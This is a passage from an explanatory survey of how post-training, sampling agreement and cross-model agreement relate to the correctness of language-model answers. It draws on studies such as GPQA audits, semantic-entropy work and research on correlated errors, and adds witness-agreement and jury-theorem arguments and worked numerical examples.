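In post-training, developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers and then to produce answers that earn a high reward. The reward often comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. This process can narrow the range of answers the model gives without making its most common answer right more often.

Suppose we ask a base model 100 questions, ten times each. Each time, it has a 70% chance of giving its most common answer to that question, and that answer is right on 70 of the questions. On each of the other 30, the chance of getting the same wrong answer all ten times is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so this would happen on about one question. If post-training raises the frequency of the most common answers to 99% without changing what they are, the chance becomes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and it would happen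 on about 27 questions. Post-training would then have made nearly all the varying errors consistent without correcting any of the most common answers.

In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. To find which stage of training causes this, Nakkiran and colleagues later compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one that had also been trained to imitate example answers, and one that had then been trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Only the last was badly calibrated. Of the two added stages, only imitation uses the same type of loss as the original training.

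*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that during reinforcement learning, the entropy of the reply's first token fell steadily and the replies became more alike in meaning and style. A model can gain reward by concentrating its replies in this way without learning any facts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

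Post-training often makes models more accurate, and it is good for a model to settle consistently on a right answer. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that calibration gets worse even when accuracy improves.

An assistant sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it assigns substantial probability to the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the probabilities at the moment when a model commits to an answer, using Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found this pattern in 16–47% of the assistant versions' hallucinations, and the share increased with model size. These hallucinations differed from correct answers in how the model divided the right answer's probability among different wordings.

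For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.4 to a wrong answer with a single wording and 0.5 to the right answer, split across three wordings. At a temperature near zero, the software would pick the wrong answer every time. At temperature 1, half the samples would be right. Asking again exposes this kind of error if the temperature is high enough.

### Certain errors on questions a model can answer

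In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly in another setting. They tested seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, both base and assistant versions, on two collections of factual questions. The figures here come from the paper's February 2025 version.

To test whether a model knew an answer, they gave it three worked examples and the question, then generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step and five more by sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted the answer as known only if all six matched the reference. They then asked the known questions in two new settings. One prompt opened with a message in the voice of a child who wanted help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and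 contained a few spelling mistakes.

For each answer they computed three measures of certainty: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that misclassified the fewest answers in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions counted as certain. Because these are shares of the errors, they don't give the chance that an answer counted as certain is wrong.

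Instruction-tuned models were more confident in their wrong answers. About a fifth of Mistral's errors in the child setting had a token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the errors from its instruction-tuned version had a probability of 0.9 or more. When Simhi and colleagues tested methods for withholding uncertain answers, the one based on the diversity of repeated samples missed the most errors.

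The Alice and Bob prompt describes Alice as the smarter student and says that Bob needs only to pass, so a model might give Bob some wrong answers to fit the story. But the child prompt gives no such hint, and it also produced high-certainty errors. For Mistral on trivia, these errors overlapped between the two prompts more than chance would predict, with a Jaccard similarity of 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

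Repeating the same prompt any number of times would not reveal these errors, but asking the plain version of the question would. The version of the paper that Simhi and colleagues published in November 2025 adds another way to detect them, using the model's internal state. This detector did better on these errors than the existing methods.

### Errors that disappear under rephrasing

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested how many of a model's errors could be fixed without giving it new information. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which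 people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah.

By this test, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, in 36% the model never gave the right answer, and in the remaining 2% it expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues call the errors in the 36% group confabulations. This is the opposite of how the term is used in the 2024 semantic entropy study, where a confabulation is an error that varies.

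The 62% figure overstates what rephrasing can do, because it includes errors that a change of temperature would have fixed, and because a model will sometimes hit the right answer by luck in dozens of attempts. The right answer was also usually in the minority. Across 30 rephrasings, the median success rate was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Rephrasing can therefore show that a model's answer is unstable, but a vote over the rephrased answers would usually return the same mistake.

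Changing the instructions had a larger effect on the stubborn errors. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors where the model never gave the right answer and never admitted doubt fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the errors that left this group had looked confident because the earlier instructions asked only for an answer. Detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

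### Illustration: a superseded drug recommendation

The drugs, guideline and results in this example are invented. A national guideline recommends drug A as the first treatment for a condition. In 2025 a new edition replaces it with drug B, because drug A has harmed patients with weak kidneys. In 2026 a doctor asks a model which drug to prescribe first. The table shows what three checks would find if the model's training text contained only the old advice, and what they would find if it also contained a little of the new advice.

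| Check | Only the old advice in the training text | Some of the new advice too |
|---|---|---|
| Ask ten times in the same words | A ten times; semantic entropy 0 | A ten times; semantic entropy 0 |
| Ask in ten different wordings | A ten times; semantic entropy 0 | A eight times, B twice; semantic entropy 0.50 |
| Read the current guideline | B | B |

Repeated sampling reveals nothing in either case. Rephrasing helps only in the second, where two of the new wordings mention "the latest guideline" and lead the model to answer from the newer text. Even then, eight out of ten answers name the wrong drug, so the doctor learns that the answers conflict but still needs the guideline to resolve the conflict.

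The last check works only if the guideline is current. If the system retrieves the old edition and adds it to the prompt, all the answers in both columns may name drug A and cite an official document for it. The doctor would then have to notice the document's date.

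## How often answers with low uncertainty are wrong

Studies that measure confident errors report rates from about 6% to nearly 50%, partly because researchers report two different shares. One is the share of a model's errors that are consistent, which a developer can use to estimate how many errors an agreement check will miss. The other is the share of consistent answers that are wrong, which is what a doctor or lawyer looking at a low uncertainty score needs to know.

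The invented counts below show that the two can move in opposite directions. Each model answers 1,000 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 400 | 840 |
| Right but varying | 200 | 60 |
| Wrong and consistent | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong and varying | 300 | 40 |
| Share of errors that are consistent | 100 of 400, or 25% | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Share of consistent answers that are wrong | 100 of 500, or 20% | 60 of 900, or 7% |

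Model Y's consistent answers are wrong only a third as often as Model X's, though reporting that "60% of errors are consistent" makes Model Y sound more dangerous.

The same thing happens with real models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) studied agents, which are models that take a series of steps, such as searches, before answering. Four models each made ten attempts at 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% were on questions it handled consistently, compared with 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But Claude was wrong on only 13% of the questions it handled consistently, and Llama on 18%.

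Larger models tend to look more like Model Y. Tan and colleagues counted errors on science questions for Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, varying errors fell sharply while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of all errors. This doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of consistent answers is wrong, because larger models also give more right answers.

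### An audit of 265,000 samples

The largest of these measurements is in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where Kaihua Ding of the University of Pennsylvania analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course had collected them for an assignment. Each person compared either the nano and mini versions of the model, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

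The 394 questions came from the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ding counted a result as right if the most common of the 50 answers was right.

Ding then calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and correctness, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rank the results identically. Across 12 combinations of set-up and benchmark, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. In all 12, agreement was somewhat informative about correctness but left most of the variation unexplained.

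The full GPT-4.1 on GPQA had the lowest figure and the highest agreement. In 77% of its results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and 48% of those high-agreement results were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Trusting only the high-agreement results would have helped little, since 52% of all its GPQA results were wrong. The smaller mini model reached 80% agreement in only 62% of results, and 36% of those were wrong. When mini reasoned step by step, that error rate fell to 28%.

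Many of the errors also persisted when the prompt changed. Participants wrote their own prompts, and most questions went to more than one person. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement while no more than 30% of the answers were right.

Ding tested how much of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions by running 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, in the original order and in two shuffled orders. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Mini chose the same option text in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both chose "D" about 15% of the time, whichever option was there, while an unbiased model would choose it about 25% of the time.

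Some of the agreement therefore came from the answers' letters rather than their scientific content. But a bias against "D" can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters to begin with. With only 48 questions, chance may account for part of the fall.

A smaller check on Anthropic's models gave similar results. Ding put the same number of GPQA questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, ten times each. Opus, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The sample was small (Opus's 36% is about 15 questions), Ding could not control temperature, and these models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer.

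The main audit has limits too. Ding chose which comparisons to emphasise after earlier analyses of the data, so their p-values describe the data rather than confirm a prediction made in advance. The participants didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did, at the same accuracy, but the differences in correlation and calibration were too small to be significant. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the 48% error rate applies to GPT-4.1 answering very hard questions directly, not to confident answers in general.

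### Stable errors in diffusion models and agents

Diffusion language models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, so researchers can see how early in a run the answer settles. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran each of four such models 20 times on each of 400 questions in science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. In 78 of the 1,600 combinations of model and question, the answer settled early, at least 90% of runs agreed on it, and it was wrong. These cases made up 4.9% of the sample and 13.4% of all errors.

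Both percentages understate how often answers with high agreement were wrong. Only 418 combinations met both conditions for stability, and 78 of those stable answers, or 19%, were wrong. The requirement to settle early also excludes most of the answers that an ordinary agreement check would accept. If those 78 errors are 13.4% of the total, there were about 582 errors. Agreement fell below 90% in only 169 combinations. Even if all of those answers were wrong, that leaves at least 413 errors among the 1,431 high-agreement answers, or 29%. The models were small, and 84% of the combinations produced the same answer in all 20 runs.

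Mehta found a much higher error rate among agents' consistent answers to hard questions. On each of 36 questions, the four models averaged less than 40% right, which gives 144 combinations of model and question. The models behaved consistently in 61 of these, and the automatic grader marked 52 of the 61 (85%) as wrong.

About 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently from the answer key. For example, one model wrote "Pasek and Paul" and the key had "Pasek & Paul". Counting these as correct leaves roughly 36 wrong answers out of 61, or about 60%. That is still high, but Mehta had defined hard questions as those the models mostly failed, so any group of answers to them would contain many errors. Under a more lenient grader, consistent runs did 9 to 16 percentage points better than inconsistent ones, even on these questions. Consistency here refers to the agent's actions, so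 two runs can make the same searches and still give different answers.

### When the grader is wrong

Mistakes in grading affect most tests of uncertainty scores, because researchers usually have software or another model decide which answers are right. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out what happens if the grader reverses a share p of the grades at random:

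measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If half the answers are right and 10% of the grades are reversed at random, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.82. Random grading mistakes pull all AUROCs towards 0.5 without changing their order.

Systematic grading mistakes are worse, because they can favour one uncertainty score over another. A grader that tends to mark long answers wrong would make any score that rises with length look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that word-overlap measures and language-model graders often marked different answers as right, which changed which uncertainty score came out best. Perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of their tests under the reference grading. When they picked the grader that favoured it most, that rose to 44%. Averaging the results from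 four different graders roughly halved the random variation.

Mistakes in the answer key are a particular problem when agreement is used to measure uncertainty. A model that can answer the question correctly will probably give the right answer every time, and the test will record a consistent error. Ding reports that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If 2% of the keys were wrong, even a perfect model would seem to make consistent errors on 2% of questions.

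### Where agreement helps

Agreement scores are based on the idea that right answers resemble a model's other answers more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, using eight datasets that covered question answering, summarization and translating questions into SQL, a database query language. They drew 30 outputs for each item, five at each of six temperatures, and measured how similar the outputs were to each other.

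On all eight datasets, correct outputs were on average more similar to the other outputs than incorrect ones were. Correct outputs also resembled one another more than incorrect outputs did. The researchers used each output's similarity to the others as a score and tested it on three of the datasets. Its best AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for average token probability and 0.54 to 0.68 for P(True).

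The result for SQL is the most convincing, because the researchers graded each query by running it and comparing the output with the correct one. For the questions and summaries, they used word overlap both to grade the answers and to measure their similarity, which may have made the score look better than it was. The AUROC for SQL was 0.76, the lowest of the three. The models were also old by current standards, and the hypothesis held less strongly for an SQL model with extra training on the task.

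Semantic entropy has also been useful on medical questions. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 1,670 questions ten times each. The questions came from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, and the researchers left out any that needed images or didn't suit short answers. According to the study's preprint, Jones (2025), the questions are not public, so the model could not have learned the answers from a published copy.

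Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, and perplexity 0.62. On a subset of 105 questions, specialists graded the answers themselves, and semantic entropy's AUROC rose to 0.97. These questions probably differed from the others in more than how they were graded, so 0.76 is the safer figure to rely on. By Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula, random mistakes would have to affect about 22% of the original grades to lower the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.76. Removing that many mistakes should also have raised perplexity's AUROC to about 0.72, but it was 0.57 on the subset, with an upper confidence limit of 0.68.

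Grouping the answers by meaning also succeeded on only 30% of the questions, although the scores remained informative when the grouping was incomplete. Some medical tests may not require repeated sampling. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, GPT-4o's token probabilities alone reached 0.87 on questions from medical licensing examinations. Those questions were multiple-choice, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.76.

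Mehta measured how often agents were right when they answered only if three runs gave the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, which was 6 to 14 percentage points better than a single run, but they left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. Answering every question by majority vote improved their accuracy by at most two points. Gemini 3 Pro gained about one point from requiring agreement and almost nothing from the vote.

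Agreement can also save computation. In a simulation on Ding's data, a system that stopped sampling once the answers converged needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50 and made no more errors. A system that passed low-agreement questions to a larger model, GPT-4.1, answered at most 36% of questions correctly, compared with 40% when every question went to mini, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on the hard questions.

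### Newer models on finance questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sources: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst examination, the Chartered Market Technician examination, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. Both models are among the newest in these studies, though both now have successors.

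They varied the prompt instead of repeating it. For each question they wrote three variants of up to ten kinds, for example by reordering the options, rewording the question, translating it or adding irrelevant detail. They scored the agreement among answers to the original and its three variants from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.8 or more as consistent.

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were consistent. But only 5.8% of the 20,792 consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones and 8.7% of all answers. Accepting only consistent answers therefore cut the error rate by about a third and kept 90% of the answers.

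Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all results. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova take this as evidence that the errors are built into the models. But their measure has few possible values when it compares only four answers. If one of the four differs, the score is 0.59, so nearly every threshold above that requires all four to match. The 23,170 results also come from only 800 questions, each used many times, so they provide less independent evidence than results from 23,170 different questions would.

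### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the error rate among all answers with the rate among answers that met each study's standard for agreement. The last column gives the factor by which agreement multiplied the odds of being right, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. The GPQA figures come from Ding, the HotpotQA figures from Mehta, and the finance figures from Zhang, Gondara and Novikova.

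| Model and questions | Standard for agreement | Wrong overall | Wrong when answers agreed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% of 50 answers | 52% | 48% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, GPQA | 80% of 50 answers | 42% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 80% of 10 answers | 42% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 80% of 10 answers | 37% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro agent, HotpotQA | 3 of 3 answers | 28% | 27% | 1.1 |
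| GPT-5 agent, HotpotQA | 3 of 3 answers | 20% | 12% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Score of 0.8 on 4 versions | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |

Most of the variation comes from how hard the questions were for the model. Agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 1.1 and 2.3, but the odds before accounting for agreement ranged from about 0.9:1 for GPT-4.1 to more than 10:1 on the finance questions. Agreement was a better signal for mini with reasoning than on the finance questions, yet mini's agreed answers were wrong nearly five times as often.

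This also explains why reasoning can make agreement safer to trust overall, even though it makes wrong answers more alike. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in the same models, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

Agreement near its ceiling raises the error rate for a different reason. If nearly every answer counts as consistent, there are too few inconsistent answers to contain all the errors. Let e be the share of all answers that are wrong and q the share that are consistent. Even if every inconsistent answer is wrong, the error rate among consistent answers must be at least

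(e − (1 − q)) / q.

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, e is 0.52 and q is 0.77, so at least 38% of the high-agreement answers had to be wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7, the minimum was 34% and the actual rate was 36%. Low agreement was a very good sign of an error in Opus's answers, but it occurred on only about six of the 48 questions.

The evidence on the number of answer options is mixed. In Ding's audit, agreement correlated with correctness more strongly on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four, even though the models got far fewer AIME questions right. Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem matched with probability 0.61 to 0.77 on GPQA and 0.10 to 0.26 on AIME.

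A model can also guess correctly when there are few options, and no score based on its output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma 3 12B got 39% of GPQA questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest, it knew 18% of them, and more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that no such score could then have an AUROC above 0.735. The agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.605.

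Having few options makes it easier for wrong answers to coincide, but a tempting wrong option or a common calculation mistake can have the same effect. Wrong answers matched almost exactly as often on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, as on GPQA. In the finance study, consistent errors were most common on FinQA, which has no options. They made up 7.5% of results there, compared with 3.8% to 5.4% on the multiple-choice examinations.

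## Whether agreement between different models is better evidence

Ten samples from one model share the same training text, shortcuts and guessing habits. Two models from different companies may not share all of these. If one splits a word into tokens that hide its letters, or was trained before Kazakhstan renamed its capital, the other may not have the same problem, so the two may disagree. How strongly their agreement supports an answer depends on how accurate each model is and how often they make the same mistake.

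### Independent witnesses

Philosophers have studied this problem with witnesses instead of models. In 1946 C. I. Lewis described several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but a false witness could tell a huge number of different stories, so "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche considers a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. Suppose each witness names the real culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 30%. If a second witness independently names Smith, it rises to 62%. A third raises it to 86%, and a fourth to 96%.

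Lewis thought this works only if each report has some credibility by itself. Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing in 1985 that if enough independent witnesses agree, truth-telling becomes the only available explanation, even if all are known to be habitual liars.

The mathematics favours Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, written by Erik Olsson, sketches a proof that Olsson published in 2002. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. The reports are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether A is true, learning of one report does not change the probability of the other. Bayes' rule then gives

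odds of A after both reports = prior odds × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)].

If a report has no credibility of its own, a witness is as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and multiplying the odds of A by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged. A witness who names the culprit only 10% of the time does no better than guessing among the ten suspects, and twenty such witnesses who all name Smith leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 10%. If witnesses do worse than guessing, each ratio is below 1 and their agreement is evidence against the claim.

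BonJour's view seems right because it is easy to give the witnesses credibility without noticing. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects is guilty, and a witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who always tells the truth, or a liar, who always lies. A single report naming Smith then raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 10% to 50%, because a liar could name any of the nine innocent suspects. The assumption gives the witness credibility even though it sounds like complete ignorance. For the report to be worthless, the witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche accepts this result but defends BonJour's wider theory, arguing that the fair test is a case where we don't know how reliable the witnesses are.

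A coherence measure uses the probabilities of the reported claims to calculate how well the reports fit together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, that no informative measure of this kind can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. This holds even when the witnesses are independent, have some credibility, and are equally reliable in both sets.

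We can't tell whether the witnesses' agreement on one of ten suspects is better evidence than agreement on one of two without knowing how reliable they are. Suppose each of two witnesses knows the culprit with some probability and otherwise guesses among all the suspects. If that probability is 60%, the suspect they agree on is guilty 97% of the time with ten suspects and 94% with two. If it is only 10%, the figures are 33% and 60%, so agreement is better evidence with two suspects, even though it is more striking with ten. In both cases, as Lewis said, agreement between independent, credible witnesses on the same claim raises its probability.

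### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a similar result about voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions for a choice between two options. Competence requires every voter to have the same probability, above one half, of being right. Independence requires that whether one voter is right does not affect the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, for example, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time, which is the reverse of the earlier example of repeated samples.

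Two jurors who never speak to each other are still not fully independent, because the same lying witness can mislead them both. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that jurors' votes depend on a shared body of evidence rather than directly on the truth. Language models from different companies are in a similar position, since they learn from many of the same websites and books.

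One repair is to treat the votes as independent given the shared evidence, but then the competence condition usually fails, because some evidence misleads most voters. Suppose the shared training text is helpful on 90% of questions, where each model has an 80% chance of being right, and misleading on the other 10%, where each has a 20% chance. One model is then right 74% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 88% of the time. Adding more models can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

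### Nine judges, about two votes

Correlation between errors reduces the value of a panel even when its members are competent. Suppose the errors of n voters all have variance σ², and every pair of voters has an error correlation of r. The average of their errors has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n. With m independent voters, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

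m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Nine voters count as nine independent voters if the correlation between them, r, is 0, as five if r is 0.1, and as one if r is 1. Adding voters can never raise this number above 1/r, so if r is 0.4, even a thousand models count as fewer than 2.5 independent voters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

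The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. On two further sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a user needs graded answers to find out which member is best.

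Kohli tried several ways to make the panel more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Keeping only the best model from each family also failed, leaving 1.93 effective votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel.

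The choice of task explains some of this. People disagreed widely about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" were disagreements with a majority opinion. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine. Human judges share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these tasks, roughly twice as many as the models.

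### The rate of false agreement

When two models judge whether claims are true, the most important figure is how often both accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this false agreement and calculates it from each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

Consider only false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that the first and second models accept. For each claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is FA − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √[p₁(1 − p₁)] and √[p₂(1 − p₂)]. Therefore

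FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. FA can't exceed the smaller error rate, because the more accurate model can't share more errors than it makes.

Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. The first term is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds nearly 2 percentage points. The table applies these rates to 1,000 false claims, of which the better model accepts 50.

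| Correlation | False claims that both models accept | Better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 45 of 50 |
| 0.3 | about 25 (2.5%) | about 25 of 50 |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 50 (5%) | 0 of 50 |

The two models have the same accuracy in every row, yet the number of undetected errors varies tenfold.

These figures are shares of the false claims. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a claim is false when both models accept it also depends on how many true claims there are. In the middle row, if the models also see 1,000 true claims and both accept 900 of them, then 25 of the 925 claims they both accept are false, or 2.7%. If there are only 100 true claims and both accept 90, then 22% of the claims they both accept are false.

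### How often models share their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They used models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

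On HELM, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

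The researchers then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. Two models from the same company agreed more often on their shared errors, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Two models from different companies agree on an estimated 60% or so of their shared errors there if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

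The regression can't explain why accurate models agree more. They may have stopped making careless mistakes, which vary between models, but still miss questions with a tempting wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may be more likely to choose them. They also suggest that newer models are becoming more alike. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise measured agreement among accurate models, just as they inflate counts of consistent errors.

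Strong models can agree on a larger share of their errors than weak models do and still give the same wrong answer less often overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and agree on 52% of those, so they share a wrong answer on about 16% of all questions. If two strong models are both wrong on 10% and agree on 74% of those, they share a wrong answer on about 7%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a measure taken only on questions every model in a group got wrong can't show whether the group answers more questions correctly.

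Other studies have found shared errors in different tasks. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, models that got the same item wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four got the same 172 (5.7%) wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that models from different providers made confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would explain.

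Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. Their errors on the same items had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme items. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent votes. The study compares this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but it takes the human figures from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

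Stronger models don't always fail more alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense questions with a misleading detail. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Similarity here is Jaccard similarity, which partly reflects how many questions each model fails, since a model with few failures can't score high when paired with one that has many.

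A more basic objection is that models may seem correlated simply because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that the excess correlation between models fell when the statistical analysis allowed questions to differ in difficulty. This finding helps in deciding whether models have become too alike, but it matters less to a doctor with one question, because a hard question and a shared mistake in the training text can both lead two models to the same wrong answer. If the doctor knew the question was hard, they could give less weight to the models' agreement.

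### Questions that every model gets wrong

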